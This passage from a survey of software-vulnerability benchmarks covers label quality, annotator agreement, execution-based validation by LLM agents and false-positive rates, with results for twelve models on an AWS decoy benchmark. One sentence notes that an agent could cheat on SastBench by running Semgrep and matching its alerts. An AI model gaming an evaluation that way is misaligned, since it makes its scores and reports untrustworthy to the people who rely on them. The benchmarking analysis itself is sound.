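More than one reason can apply to the same case. Suppose a project has an optional component that uses the flawed code and is off by default. The default program never reaches the flaw, so "code not reachable" applies. An attack would need somebody to turn the component on, so "requires configuration" also applies. The precedence rule selects "code not reachable".

GPT-5.5 often answered "requires configuration" in cases like this. Shi and colleagues reviewed five of these cases where the label was "code not reachable", and found that both explanations were valid in four of them. In those four, the model broke the precedence rule, but its explanation of the software was correct. Its answer may be more useful to a maintainer than the label, because it shows that turning on the component would expose the project.

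Four cases are about 5% of the benchmark, so they could lower a model's accuracy on reasons by up to five percentage points. They don't affect its accuracy on status, because both answers mean "not affected". This is one reason to trust the benchmark's status labels more than its reasons.

### Agreement between annotators

Before dividing up the work, all five annotators independently labelled the same 15 cases. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.667. Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement that would arise by chance:

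κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of annotator pairs who agree, averaged over all cases. Pₑ is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all the labels the annotators gave would match. It equals the sum of the squares of each label's share of the total. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

For a single case, the share of agreeing pairs is Σ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)], where n is the number of annotators and nⱼ is the number who chose label j. Here is an invented example with five annotators and four cases:

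| Case | "Affected" | "Not affected" | Share of pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1.0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1.0 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 0.4 |

Five annotators form ten pairs. In case D, one pair agrees on "affected" and three pairs agree on "not affected", so its agreement is 4 / 10 = 0.4. Average agreement over the four cases is P = 0.85. Seven of the 20 labels are "affected", so Pₑ = 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) ≈ 0.67.

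That nearly matches the value for VEX-Bench, even though these annotators were unanimous on three of the four cases. Kappa is lower than raw agreement because people who mostly answer "not affected" will often agree by chance.

Shi and colleagues don't specify whether they calculated kappa from the two statuses or from all five labels. If the 15 cases had the same mix of labels as the finished benchmark, a kappa of 0.667 means two annotators agreed about 86% of the time on status, or about 79% of the time on the full label. Either figure is close to the 82% that Risse and colleagues reported for two researchers judging single functions, so access to the whole project evidently doesn't make the judgement easy.

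The 0.667 measures agreement before the annotators discussed their disagreements and settled on shared criteria. Their later labels should be more consistent, but the team did not report a second round showing by how much. The value is also only a rough estimate because it comes from just fifteen cases.

### What a second reader adds

After the shared round, each annotator labelled different cases, and at least one colleague reviewed each label. The reviewers confirmed 88.3% of the first labels, and the annotators settled the rest by discussion. The percentage matches 53 out of 60, which suggests that it covers the 60 cases left after the shared 15.

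This percentage is not comparable with the agreement in the first round, because the reviewers were checking an existing label. A reviewer who has just read a plausible argument for "not affected" may search less hard for a counterexample than one starting afresh.

The problem is probably worse for "code not reachable" labels than for "affected" labels. An "affected" label comes with a path through the code that a reviewer can follow in a few minutes. "Code not reachable" means that no such path exists, and a reviewer has to repeat the whole search to be sure. Half of the cases in VEX-Bench have that label.

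People do overlook call paths. Joern marked 123 functions in asciinema as unreachable, and the hand-built call graph agreed on 66 of them, but Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski saw 57 of those 66 run. Some of the discrepancy may be a matter of definition, since the people who built the graph may not have counted property reads as calls.

A blind second labelling would show how reliable the labels are. Relabelling all 75 cases would take one person about a working week, at half an hour per case.

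### What the repository does not show

Whether a flaw is exploitable can depend on facts that are not in the source code. In CISA's example, a product that contains EternalBlue, a flaw in Windows file sharing, is not affected if the network ports an attack needs are closed and the user cannot open them. If the ports are closed on the machine itself, the source repository would not show it.

The labels in VEX-Bench therefore describe each project under its default or documented settings. An administrator who has turned on the dangerous option in Airflow is exposed, even though the benchmark's label is "not affected".

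Flaws in frameworks are also hard to label. Other developers build their programs on Dubbo, for example, and whether an attacker can reach a flaw in it may depend on their code, which an annotator of Dubbo's repository cannot see.

### Which cases enter the set

The choice of projects also limits what the benchmark represents. They are among the most popular on GitHub, and their developers may manage dependencies more carefully than most. The benchmark does not cover JavaScript.

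The requirement that a pull request name a CVE is even more restrictive. Hasan and colleagues followed 1,677 updates to fixed versions in Maven and found no linked pull request or issue for 41.7% of them. In a sample of the rest, only about 7% had a linked pull request or issue that mentioned the vulnerability. These figures suggest that fewer than 5% of such updates would pass the first step of VEX-Bench's selection. Projects like pmd-core, whose developers never responded, would also be missing.

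This could shift the share of affected cases in either direction. Developers may be more likely to name a CVE when they think it threatens their project, which would raise the share. But they may also copy the CVE number from a scanner's alert without looking into it.

### How other sets compare

Other studies of vulnerable dependencies report very different shares of positives. For npm, the main package system for JavaScript, *SōjiTantei* (Chinthanet, Gaikovina Kula and colleagues, 2021) used 60 projects that an earlier team had checked by hand.

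| Study | Ecosystem | Method | What counts as positive | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinthanet and colleagues | npm | Manual review | Project reaches the vulnerable code | 35% (21 of 60 projects) |
| Shi and colleagues | Go, Java, Python | Expert review | Flaw is exploitable in the project | 29% (22 of 75 pairs) |
| Wu and colleagues | Maven | Call graph | Project reaches the vulnerable code | 10.4% (average per library) |
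| Zhou and colleagues | Python, Rust, Ruby, PHP | Manual review | Vulnerable code found in the project | 8% (9 of 113 alerts) |
| Mir and colleagues | Maven | Call graph | Package reaches the vulnerable code | 1.2% (of 1.1 million packages) |

Only VEX-Bench's reviewers judged exploitability. The other studies used looser criteria, so the share of exploitable cases in their samples could be lower than the table shows. But the two studies based on call graphs may have missed real paths.

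In the npm study, Chinthanet and colleagues built a static analyser and ran it on the same 60 projects. It missed 10 of the 21 that reached the vulnerable code because it could not parse newer JavaScript syntax. In a larger sample, it flagged 33 of 727 projects (4.5%) as reaching the vulnerable code. A benchmark that took its labels from this tool would have far fewer positives than one labelled by hand, and many of its negatives could be wrong.

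The results of the two Maven studies differ by a factor of almost nine, partly because the studies counted different things. Mir and colleagues included dependencies of dependencies, which a package is less likely to use. Their figures imply a share of about 2% for direct dependencies alone. Wu and colleagues considered only libraries that at least some dependent projects call, and gave each library equal weight regardless of how many projects depend on it.

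Even with perfect labels, the share of positives in a benchmark also depends heavily on which CVEs its makers include. Mir and colleagues found that 0.5% of the packages depending on a vulnerable version of the data-processing library jackson-databind could reach its flaw, compared with 3% for the XML library dom4j. Wu and colleagues found 28 libraries for which this figure was over 80%.

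## Labels tested by running the code

A label taken from a fixing commit or an expert's reading is a judgement about what the code would do if it ran, and the most direct way to check it is to run the code.

The usual experiment compares a program before and after a fix. For the image library, a tester would create an image whose header gives a false width and open it with both versions. The tester would then check each run with a test oracle, a rule or tool for determining whether the run showed the flaw. If the oracle detects a write past the end of allocated memory in the old version and nothing in the new one, the tester has good evidence that the old version contained the flaw and that the fix removed it.

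*VulValidate* runs the code before and after the fix with the same calling program, input, environment and oracle, so any difference between the results should come from the fix. If the fix changed several functions, the tester still has to work out which one was vulnerable.

For memory errors, the oracle is usually a sanitizer, a compiler feature that adds checks around risky operations and stops the program with a report when a check fails. Without those checks, a program that writes one byte past the end of a buffer may keep running with no visible error.

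### Why the fixed version has to run too

A badly built test can crash a program whether or not it contains the flaw being tested. In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Bo Chen (2026) re-ran 102 cases from an earlier project that used LLM agents to reproduce CVEs. For 30 cases that had seemed to show the flaw, Chen also got a result from the patched version, and in 20 of them the patched version gave the same signal. One test for CVE-2020-1967, an OpenSSL flaw, crashed the library by passing it a null pointer, which is unrelated to the CVE and also crashes the patched version.

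The figure of 20 out of 30 is probably too harsh, because some of the "patched" builds used old package sources that didn't contain the fix. A repeated signal in those builds is weak evidence against the test. But in 7 of 19 cases, the test still reported the flaw when Chen gave the program a harmless input, and in 58 of the 102 cases, the script named a different CVE from the one it was supposed to reproduce.

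Oracles can also miss real flaws. In the Log4Shell case, the attack worked, but the oracle reported a failure because it checked for a marker file that the attack never created.

### What a failed search can prove

A single run can show that a flaw exists, at least under the tested conditions, but it can't rule one out, because it tests only one input and most programs accept far more than anyone could try.

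Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found. Automated testing tools had run the line containing it five million times. Either the tools never ran the line with values that trigger the flaw, or their oracles did not detect the failure.

*Patch2Vuln* (2026) gives a smaller example. Its agent compared Linux packages from before and after security updates. For the XML parser Expat, the agent correctly worked out that the update guarded against an integer overflow. It then tried 41 inputs on both versions and saw no difference. Overflows of this kind often need very large inputs, so the failed search was weak evidence that the old version was safe.

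Evidence from running code is also scarce. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 78.9% of CVEs have no public proof of concept (an input or small program that triggers the flaw). It also mentions a benchmark whose makers processed 448 CVEs and got 23 working cases. Someone who wants labels backed by execution can start from flaws that already have a trigger or try to build triggers for existing labels.

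### Sets that start from a crash

Google's OSS-Fuzz service continually feeds random inputs to more than 1,000 open-source programs and saves the ones that cause crashes. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) started with 8,921 of OSS-Fuzz's security reports and has reproduced 6,138, from 311 C and C++ projects. It includes a case only if the saved input crashes a rebuilt copy of the vulnerable version and doesn't crash the fixed one. Rebuilding is the hard part because old code often needs old dependencies and build tools. In a random sample of 100 reports, ARVO's software reproduced 81 and Google's tool reproduced 37.

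Mei and colleagues also found 1,519 faulty reports in the source data, including more than 300 on flaws that OSS-Fuzz had marked as fixed but that still crashed the latest version of the program. In another case, the change recorded as the fix had only edited a README file, and the real fix came nearly two years later.

A flaw may remain after the crash stops, because developers may have changed the build settings or the test program so that the saved input no longer reaches it. After checking 300 cases by hand, Mei and colleagues estimated that 89.4% of the commits ARVO identifies as fixes are correct. The rate for the whole set could be lower, because they drew the sample from cases that also appear in an older dataset, and those have far fewer dependencies on average (0.83, against 4.05 for ARVO's cases in general).

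*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) turns 1,368 ARVO cases and 139 newer ones into a test for agents. The agent gets the vulnerable code and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. During the evaluation, agents produced 759 inputs that crashed a fixed version. Wang and colleagues traced 18 cases to incomplete fixes and replaced those versions with later ones. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), has 920 vulnerabilities and also tests whether agents can discover and repair them.

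*SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) began with CVE records rather than fuzzing results. It found 898 candidates with sanitizer reports and used LLM agents to rebuild each program, produce a triggering input and prepare a fix. The agents rebuilt the program in 81.7% of cases, produced a trigger in 39.4% of those, and prepared a fix in 69.2% of the cases with a trigger. Two people then inspected all 200 cases that passed the three steps, which were 22.3% of the candidates. The agents' work cost an average of $0.87 per case.

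All three sets consist mainly of memory errors in C and C++, because sanitizers detect those reliably. ARVO's method can't find a missing permission check, which doesn't crash anything, and it excludes race conditions that are hard to repeat. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) extends the approach to browser engines and the Linux kernel, and runs each input several times on both versions, but its oracle still relies on crashes. A detector's score on any of these sets is poor evidence of how well it finds other kinds of flaws, such as SQL injection in a web application.

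### Starting from a label

VulValidate works in the other direction. Its makers took all 35,849 functions that their copies of Big-Vul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul label vulnerable, and had an agent try to make each flaw appear. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0, running in the company's Claude Code tool. It worked through six stages for each function:

1. It reconstructs the project as it was just before the fixing commit, and compares the dataset's copy of the function with the original.
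2. It studies the fix and the surrounding code, then writes a plan. The plan states the suspected cause, the operation in dispute, a way to reach it and an oracle that could detect the failure.
3. It runs attempts against the vulnerable version and adjusts them. If the program never enters the function, the agent changes the input or the route. If the program enters the function but skips the disputed operation, the agent changes the conditions.
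4. It replays a successful input on both versions and traces the failure to a particular function.
5. It saves the code, inputs, logs and failed attempts, and repeats the experiment in a fresh container.
6. It assigns an outcome.

The agent runs the whole project where possible. Otherwise it extracts the function and calls it from a small test program, which has to preserve the checks and conditions that apply in real use. The agent can choose oracles for hangs, permission errors and injection as well as memory errors, so the audit can cover more kinds of flaw than ARVO does. But the three datasets contain only C and C++ code, and about a third of the distinct functions it confirmed belong to three memory-error CWE types.

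There are four possible outcomes:

- **Confirmed:** a run showed a real flaw, and the evidence ties it to the labelled function.
- **Label correction:** the evidence rejects the label, and the function becomes a negative.
- **Attacked but undecided:** the code ran, but the evidence supports neither decision.
- **Not successfully measured:** the agent never got a usable run, for example because the project would not build.

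VulValidate can count a function as "confirmed" even if the flaw also appears in the fixed version, because it tests only whether the labelled function was vulnerable. ARVO would exclude such a case because it needs a working fix for each flaw. A flaw confirmed by VulValidate may therefore not be the one in the CVE record.

Overturning a label takes more evidence. The record has to pass seven checks:

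| Check | What the record must show |
|---|---|
| Measured execution | A replay script, exit codes and complete logs |
| Function execution | The labelled function ran |
| Attack input | A saved input or condition aimed at the suspected flaw |
| Oracle relevance | The oracle could have detected that flaw |
| Search scope | What the agent tried, within what limits, and why it stopped |
| Source completeness | The tested function matches the complete one in the project's history |
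| Patch execution | The disputed operation, line or branch ran |

One BigVul entry contained only 23 lines of a 129-line function. The invalid memory access was in the missing part, so the fragment ran without error. In two other entries, the attack reached the labelled functions but never ran the branches that the fix had changed.

Besides passing all seven checks, the agent must explain, based on the source code and the attack, why the function is safe. For instance, an existing check in the code might handle the dangerous value correctly. Without this requirement, the FFmpeg line might have been labeled "safe" after its five million uneventful runs.

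### One commit, four labels

The process can separate a faulty function from others changed in the same commit. For example, the listed fix for CVE-2019-11922 in zstd, Facebook's compression library, changed four functions, so BigVul labels all four vulnerable. In three of them, the commit only added debugging messages.

The agent rebuilt the library from just before the fix and eventually got a sanitizer report of a one-byte write just past the end of a 192-byte output buffer. The write was reported inside `ZSTD_buildCTable`, the only function whose behaviour the commit had changed. With the same input, the fixed version stopped normally and returned an error because the output buffer was too small. Adding the missing size check to that function removed the bad write, so the agent confirmed the function's label.

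The other three labels were wrong. One function appeared in the crash report only because it had called `ZSTD_buildCTable`, and the other two did not appear in the report. The agent recorded that all three functions had run, including the lines that the commit changed, without a fault of their own. It corrected their labels to "safe".

The agent's first attempt had also produced a sanitizer report, but the bad write was in its own test program and no zstd code had run. The agent discarded that attempt. An oracle that counted any sanitizer report as success would have confirmed the label for the wrong reason.

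The CVE record classifies the flaw as a race condition, while the agent observed a missing size check. VulValidate records the disagreement but still counts the function as vulnerable.

### What the audit found

The outcomes differ greatly between the datasets:

| Outcome | BigVul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 4,412 (40.5%) | 5,537 (92.2%) | 10,561 (55.7%) | 20,510 (57.2%) |
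| Label correction | 4,730 (43.4%) | 87 (1.4%) | 2,002 (10.6%) | 6,819 (19.0%) |
| Attacked but undecided | 1,480 (13.6%) | 374 (6.2%) | 6,127 (32.3%) | 7,981 (22.3%) |
| Not successfully measured | 278 (2.6%) | 6 (0.1%) | 255 (1.3%) | 539 (1.5%) |
| Total | 10,900 | 6,004 | 18,945 | 35,849 |

If the agent's decisions are right, between 40% and 57% of BigVul's labels are correct, depending on how many of the unresolved cases were labelled correctly. For DiverseVul the range is 56% to 89%, which is too wide to add much to what the hand audits found. For PrimeVul it is 92% to 99%, so its two strict labelling rules seem to have worked.

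The corrected datasets sensibly leave out the unresolved functions, but this probably makes the remaining flaws easier on average, since an agent triggered each of them. Merging the three sets and removing exact duplicates leaves 15,890 distinct vulnerable functions.

The audit took about 20 minutes of agent time per function and cost $60,000 in total, or about $1.67 per function. At that rate, auditing the 300 functions that Risse and colleagues spent more than 150 hours on would cost about $500.

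### How far to trust the decisions

Two of VulValidate's developers reviewed 581 randomly chosen decisions, 300 confirmations and 281 corrections, without seeing what the agent had decided. They supported 90% to 92% of the confirmations, depending on the dataset, and 93% to 99% of the corrections. They judged 12 of the other 36 decisions to be wrong and 24 to lack enough evidence. In one PrimeVul case, the failure happened in a caller before the input reached the labelled function.

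These rates matter most for PrimeVul, where the agent confirmed 92% of the labels. The reviewers supported 91 of the 100 PrimeVul confirmations they checked. If the same rate holds for the rest, about 84% of PrimeVul's labels have a confirmation that reviewers would support.

The review is limited because the reviewers had helped to write the criteria and worked from the inputs and logs that the agent had saved. If the agent had overlooked a way to trigger a flaw, they could easily have overlooked it too. The agent also made each decision in a single run, so nobody knows how often it would reach the same one again.

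The researchers also compared the agent's decisions with labels from earlier hand audits, using Cohen's kappa, a version of kappa for two raters:

| Comparison | Dataset | Functions compared | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and Risse and colleagues | BigVul | 92 | 77% | 0.55 |
| Agent and Croft and colleagues | BigVul | 63 | 68% | 0.36 |
| Risse and colleagues and Croft and colleagues | BigVul | 70 | 77% | 0.55 |
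| Agent and Risse and colleagues | DiverseVul | 87 | 78% | 0.50 |

On BigVul, the agent agreed with Risse and colleagues about as well as the two human teams agreed with each other. The comparison slightly favors the agent because it leaves out functions on which the agent reached no decision.

Most of the 21 disagreements with Risse and colleagues on BigVul concern what counts as vulnerable. In 17 of them, the agent confirmed a function that Risse and colleagues considered secure. They thought the CVE's flaw was in a different function in 7 of these cases, and that the commit was not a security fix in the other 10. VulValidate accepts any security-relevant flaw that the evidence ties to the labelled function, even if it isn't the reported one. The agent confirmed 48 of the 92 functions compared, so Risse and colleagues would have rejected about a third of its confirmations.

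A confirmation also doesn't show that an attacker can reach the flaw. The agent may have called the function directly from a test program, with values that no outsider could supply in the real project. VulValidate can therefore support a "vulnerable" label on a function, but not an "affected" label on a project–vulnerability pair.

### Re-scoring detectors with the corrected labels

VulValidate trained five detectors on the original labels, then tested them against both the original and the corrected labels without changing their parameters. With the corrected labels, F1 fell for all five detectors, by 0.04 to 0.27 on BigVul and by 0.05 to 0.09 on DiverseVul.

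LineVul, which is based on a small pretrained code model, shows the effect most clearly. Its results on BigVul were:

| Test set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.907 | 0.809 | 0.855 |
| Corrected labels | 0.467 | 0.816 | 0.594 |
| Corrected labels, without the relabelled functions | 0.757 | 0.816 | 0.785 |

Relabelling accounts for only part of the fall in precision from 0.907 to 0.467, because the set of test cases also changed. The corrected set leaves out unresolved functions and duplicates and has a smaller share of positives.

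The last row helps separate these effects. Under the original labels, LineVul raised about 10 false alarms for every 100 correct ones. Under the corrected labels it raised about 114, but only about 32 once the researchers removed the functions that the audit had relabelled as safe, so those functions account for roughly 82 of the 114. LineVul had learned from training data in which such functions were labelled vulnerable, and it kept flagging them.

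Much of the remaining increase, from 10 to 32, probably comes from the loss of positives. The audit confirmed only 40% of BigVul's vulnerable labels, while most of the functions labelled safe stayed in the set. When there are fewer real flaws to find, the same number of false alarms lowers precision more.

Retraining on the corrected labels raised F1 for four of the five detectors on each dataset. LineVul's score on BigVul rose from 0.594 to 0.665. But when the researchers left the relabelled functions out of the test, retraining lowered its F1 from 0.785 to 0.715, and three other detectors also did worse on BigVul. Much of the gain on BigVul seems to come from learning not to flag the relabelled functions, with more real flaws missed as a result. On DiverseVul, four of the five detectors still improved with those functions left out. The researchers trained each detector only once per setting,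 so small differences may be due to chance.

The audit covered only functions labelled vulnerable, and the corrected datasets keep most of the original "safe" labels unchecked, so some of LineVul's remaining false alarms may be real flaws.

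## Where the safe cases come from, and how matched pairs are scored

The false positive rate is the share of safe cases that a detector flags, so it depends on which safe cases the benchmark's makers chose. For example, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained five code models on PrimeVul, the dataset they introduced in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, and tested each model on two sets of functions. The full test set has 25,216 safe functions, and the commits that fixed the vulnerabilities had left nearly all of them unchanged. The paired test set has 564 safe functions, each the repaired version of a vulnerable one.

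The published accuracy and F1 imply that StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter model, flagged about 0.6% of the safe functions in the full set. It flagged 9.4% of the repaired functions. For the other four models, the rate rose from about 1% to between 12% and 14%. Only the safe code differed between the two tests.

### Functions that no fix touched

Most large collections take their negatives from functions that a fixing commit did not change. These require no extra work to collect, and most are easy to classify as safe. Suppose a crude detector flags any function that writes to memory inside a loop. In the image library, it would flag the resizing function but pass the one that returns an image's height, the one that prints the version number and dozens of similar functions. If only 5 of 100 unchanged functions write to memory in a loop, the detector's false positive rate is 5%, even though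 it cannot distinguish safe writes from unsafe ones.

Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, tested how well a classifier can detect vulnerabilities from this kind of shallow evidence. They reduced each function in PrimeVul to 23 numbers, such as its counts of loops, local variables, `goto` statements and heap allocations, and trained a classifier on those numbers alone. It reached an F1 of 20.3%. The best fine-tuned language model, UniXcoder, reached 20.7%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. Random guessing gave 4.4%. A classifier using just one of the 23 numbers still achieved more than 90% of the language models' performance.

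Equal scores don't prove that the language models rely on the same evidence, so Weissberg and colleagues ran two further tests. Combining the language models' output with the counts in one classifier brought no improvement, which suggests that the two overlap. When the researchers changed the value of a metric in the code, the models' predictions tended to shift by a corresponding amount, which is fairly good evidence of a causal link. But the counts only matched a poor F1 of about 20%, and the fine-tuned models had at most about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o, tested without fine-tuning, scored 5.3%. The study provides little evidence about recent models that reason at length or work as agents.

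The counts probably work because long, complicated functions have more room for mistakes than the short ones that make up much of the unchanged code. The advantage should largely disappear when the negatives are repaired functions, because a repair such as adding a width check to the resizing function changes a few of the 23 counts by one or two.

Synthetic test suites can also contain clues to the answer. The OWASP Benchmark, for example, is a set of artificial Java programs. *OpenAnt* (2026), which describes an LLM-based scanner, warns that artefacts in the benchmark's test cases let a model infer the type of flaw without analysing the code. It also cites a finding that detectors were on average 10.5% more accurate on synthetic sets such as Juliet than on real code.

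### Repaired functions

The crude detector's false positive rate would approach 100% on repaired functions. The resizing function, for example, still writes to memory in a loop after the maintainers add their check, so the detector flags it both before and after the repair.

Repaired functions also have drawbacks as negatives. Feiglin and Dar (2026) point out in *SastBench* that a patch may fail to remove the flaw or may introduce a new one, in which case a correct alarm counts as false. CyberGym found 18 such incomplete fixes. A conspicuous patch, such as a prominent new length check, may also signal to a model that the flaw has been fixed, which would make the reported false positive rate too low. Finally, repaired functions are a small and unusual part of the safe code that a detector scans in practice, since most safe code never had the flaw.

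### Alerts from a conventional scanner

Companies that run a static scanner get a long list of alerts and have to sort the real ones from the false ones. SastBench simulates this task. Its 299 positives come from CVEs reported after February 2025, later than the training data of the models tested. For the negatives, Feiglin and Dar ran the free edition of the scanner Semgrep on the same repositories as they were before the fixes, then grouped the alerts by type of flaw into 2,438 groups.

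The benchmark treats an alert as false, without anyone reviewing it, if its CWE type differs from that of the known flaw and it lies outside every function with a known flaw. Some of these alerts may well point to real flaws. Feiglin and Dar cite estimates that 8% to 30% of scanner warnings are relevant to security, and if even 5% of the groups pointed to real flaws, the benchmark would have about 120 unrecorded vulnerabilities among its negatives. They argue that the noise is small because stronger models improved in both precision and recall. They also read a handful of cases that every model got wrong and found the labels correct. D2A uses a cruder rule and treats every alert that still appears after a fix as false.

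Alerts make hard negatives because a scanner has already selected them for looking dangerous. The best agent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions written by a security researcher, found 58% of the real flaws and, judging by its published scores, also flagged about 35% of the supposedly false alerts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with similar instructions found 72% of the flaws and flagged about 55% of the supposedly false alerts. The crude detector's rate would depend on Semgrep's rules. If those rules singled out memory writes in loops, the detector would flag nearly every alert.

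In SastBench the positives and negatives come from different sources, so a detector could score well by recognising where a case came from. To test for this, Feiglin and Dar trained ordinary classifiers on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text. The classifiers saw one embedding per case and could not open the repository. The best one, a small neural network, reached a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.26 on repositories it had not trained on. This coefficient is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

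They describe this as limited success and conclude that shortcuts are unlikely to explain a strong score. But the classifier's 0.26 is well above their best agent's 0.148. The comparison favours the classifier, which had trained on three quarters of the benchmark while the agents had trained on none of it, and an embedding also captures some of what the code does. Still, a future detector trained on this kind of data could beat every agent in the study without examining any repository. Feiglin and Dar acknowledge that an agent could also cheat by running Semgrep and checking whether the lines in question match its alerts.

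### Traps that a reviewer has checked

For *RealVuln*, Pellew and Raza (2026) manually reviewed 26 Python web applications that developers had deliberately made vulnerable for teaching or hacking contests. They labelled 676 flaws and 120 traps, which are pieces of safe code that look suspicious. One trap is a login function that passes a visitor's input to a database query. It looks vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a query, but the database library automatically keeps the input separate from the command.

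The reviewers judged each trap to be safe, which makes these labels more trustworthy than SastBench's. The traps also give some protection against memorisation. Because the applications are public, a model may have learned in training that a certain file has many vulnerabilities, but that doesn't help it identify the safe code in the same file.

RealVuln has few traps, however, so each one moves the false positive rate by 0.8 percentage points. Traps are also the only true negatives in its scoring, so the rate applies only to suspicious-looking code and would probably be much lower on the rest of the application. Pellew and Raza sell Kolega.Dev, one of the scanners they tested.

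### The Deception Benchmark

In September 2026, AWS released a benchmark whose safe cases are written to look vulnerable. It has 14,822 samples in 16 languages, covering more than 70 CWE types. Only 9,695 count towards the score. The other 5,127 are mixed in without being marked, and the labels are secret, so developers can't easily tune a detector to the answers.

AWS's *The state of AI for security* describes two kinds of scored case. In the 6,988 code-level samples, a vulnerable and a safe variant differ by a subtle fix. In the 2,707 environment-gated samples, the code stays the same and the deployment changes. For example, a program may have a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an attacker make it send requests to other machines on the company's network. One variant comes with a network policy that blocks those requests, and the other doesn't.

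AWS generated the benchmark's samples and repeatedly tested each one against leading models, making it harder if the models classified it correctly. *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (Pogorelec, 2026) also reports that AWS excluded samples that models could classify easily. The process used tens of billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

The labels went through a loop of their own:

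1. Several reviewers judged each label independently. They could see neither one another's answers nor the reasoning behind the original label.
2. If they disagreed, an adjudication step weighed the original reasoning against the objection, and people reviewed whatever remained unresolved.
3. A sample that stayed in dispute moved to the unscored pool. AWS never changed a label.
4. The loop continued until reviewers contested less than 3% of the scored set, with a target of less than 1% after human adjudication.

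People then checked 100 randomly chosen scored samples and found no wrong labels, but with a sample this small, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. AWS says that a mistaken objection can remove a sample but never introduce a wrong label. That is true, but a label that was wrong from the start would remain if every reviewer made the same mistake.

### Twelve models, two prompts

The 12 models come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and Mistral. Each answered in a single pass, without tools. The direct prompt asked for a verdict, while the proof-of-exploit prompt, as its name suggests, tied a verdict of "vulnerable" to a demonstration of how an attack would work. Accuracy, false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) were as follows, all in per cent:

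| Model | Direct: accuracy | FPR | FNR | Proof of exploit: accuracy | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9 | 92.5 | 0.9 | 58.9 | 58.6 | 23.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.9 | 87.8 | 1.3 | 62.9 | 63.6 | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.2 | 81.0 | 1.5 | 77.7 | 10.1 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.8 | 84.2 | 1.1 | 72.2 | 10.2 | 44.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 0.0 | 75.6 | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.9 | 91.3 | 0.1 | 75.8 | 42.7 | 7.0 |
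| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.3 | 85.5 | 0.9 | 75.9 | 32.0 | 16.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.8 | 95.7 | 0.2 | 75.8 | 32.5 | 16.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 5.2 | 79.3 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.9 | 74.7 | 2.2 | 74.7 | 31.8 | 19.2 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 56.3 | 89.2 | 1.2 | 70.1 | 45.2 | 15.5 |
| Mistral Large | 52.2 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 65.5 | 49.3 | 20.6 |

AWS suggests that a tool for production use should keep both error rates below 10%, but none of the 24 configurations does. GPT-5.4 with the proof-of-exploit prompt is very close to the limit for false alarms but misses a third of the flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 misses only 7% of the flaws but flags 43% of the safe code.

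With the direct prompt, every model except Opus 5 called almost everything vulnerable. Mistral Large flagged every vulnerable sample and 99% of the safe ones. Its accuracy of 52.2% is close to the share of vulnerable samples in the scored set, which is about 52% based on the published rates.

With the proof-of-exploit prompt, the gap between recall and false positive rate grew for all 12 models. For GPT-5.4 it went from 17.5 to 56.3 percentage points. Withdrawing alarms at random would have shrunk the gap, so the prompt did more than make the models less likely to raise alarms. It helped some models much more than others. GPT-5.4 did far better with it than the newer GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so a ranking from one prompt is weak evidence of how the models would rank with another.

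### How far the results reach

GPT-5.6 Sol's false positive rate of 92% was measured on decoys, so it doesn't predict how often the model would flag ordinary safe code. AWS removed the safe samples that were easy for models, and ordinary code consists mostly of easy cases. The decoy rates are closer to how often a model would flag the most misleading safe code. About half the samples in the set are also vulnerable, which is far from the balance in real code.

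The filtering seems to have made mainly the safe samples hard to classify. AWS says it discards samples that a model easily gets right, but with the direct prompt, 11 of the 12 models missed at most 2.2% of the vulnerable samples. Perhaps AWS kept or discarded the two variants together, so a vulnerable sample stayed in if the models misclassified its safe twin. AWS doesn't name the models it used for hardening. If some of them are also in the results table, the filter may have put them at a disadvantage, because it removed cases they could solve and kept cases that only the other models could solve.

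Dropping disputed samples makes the labels cleaner but removes the cases on which competent reviewers disagree, which take up much of a security team's time.

Whether the environment-gated samples are safe depends on how "safe" is defined. When a network policy blocks the attack, the program is still vulnerable but not exploitable in that deployment, and AWS labels it safe. A model that answers "vulnerable" has arguably described the code correctly, and many engineers would want to know about the flaw in case the policy is later relaxed. These samples make up 28% of the scored set, and AWS reports that models did worse on them than on the code-level ones.

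AWS also has a commercial interest, since it sells security tools, and a finding that general-purpose models raise too many false alarms helps sellers of specialised products. But it also published poor results for Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite. The 12 models include neither Google's models nor GPT-6 Astra, although AWS mentions that Astra crossed OpenAI's threshold for critical cybersecurity capability.

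### Would agents do better?

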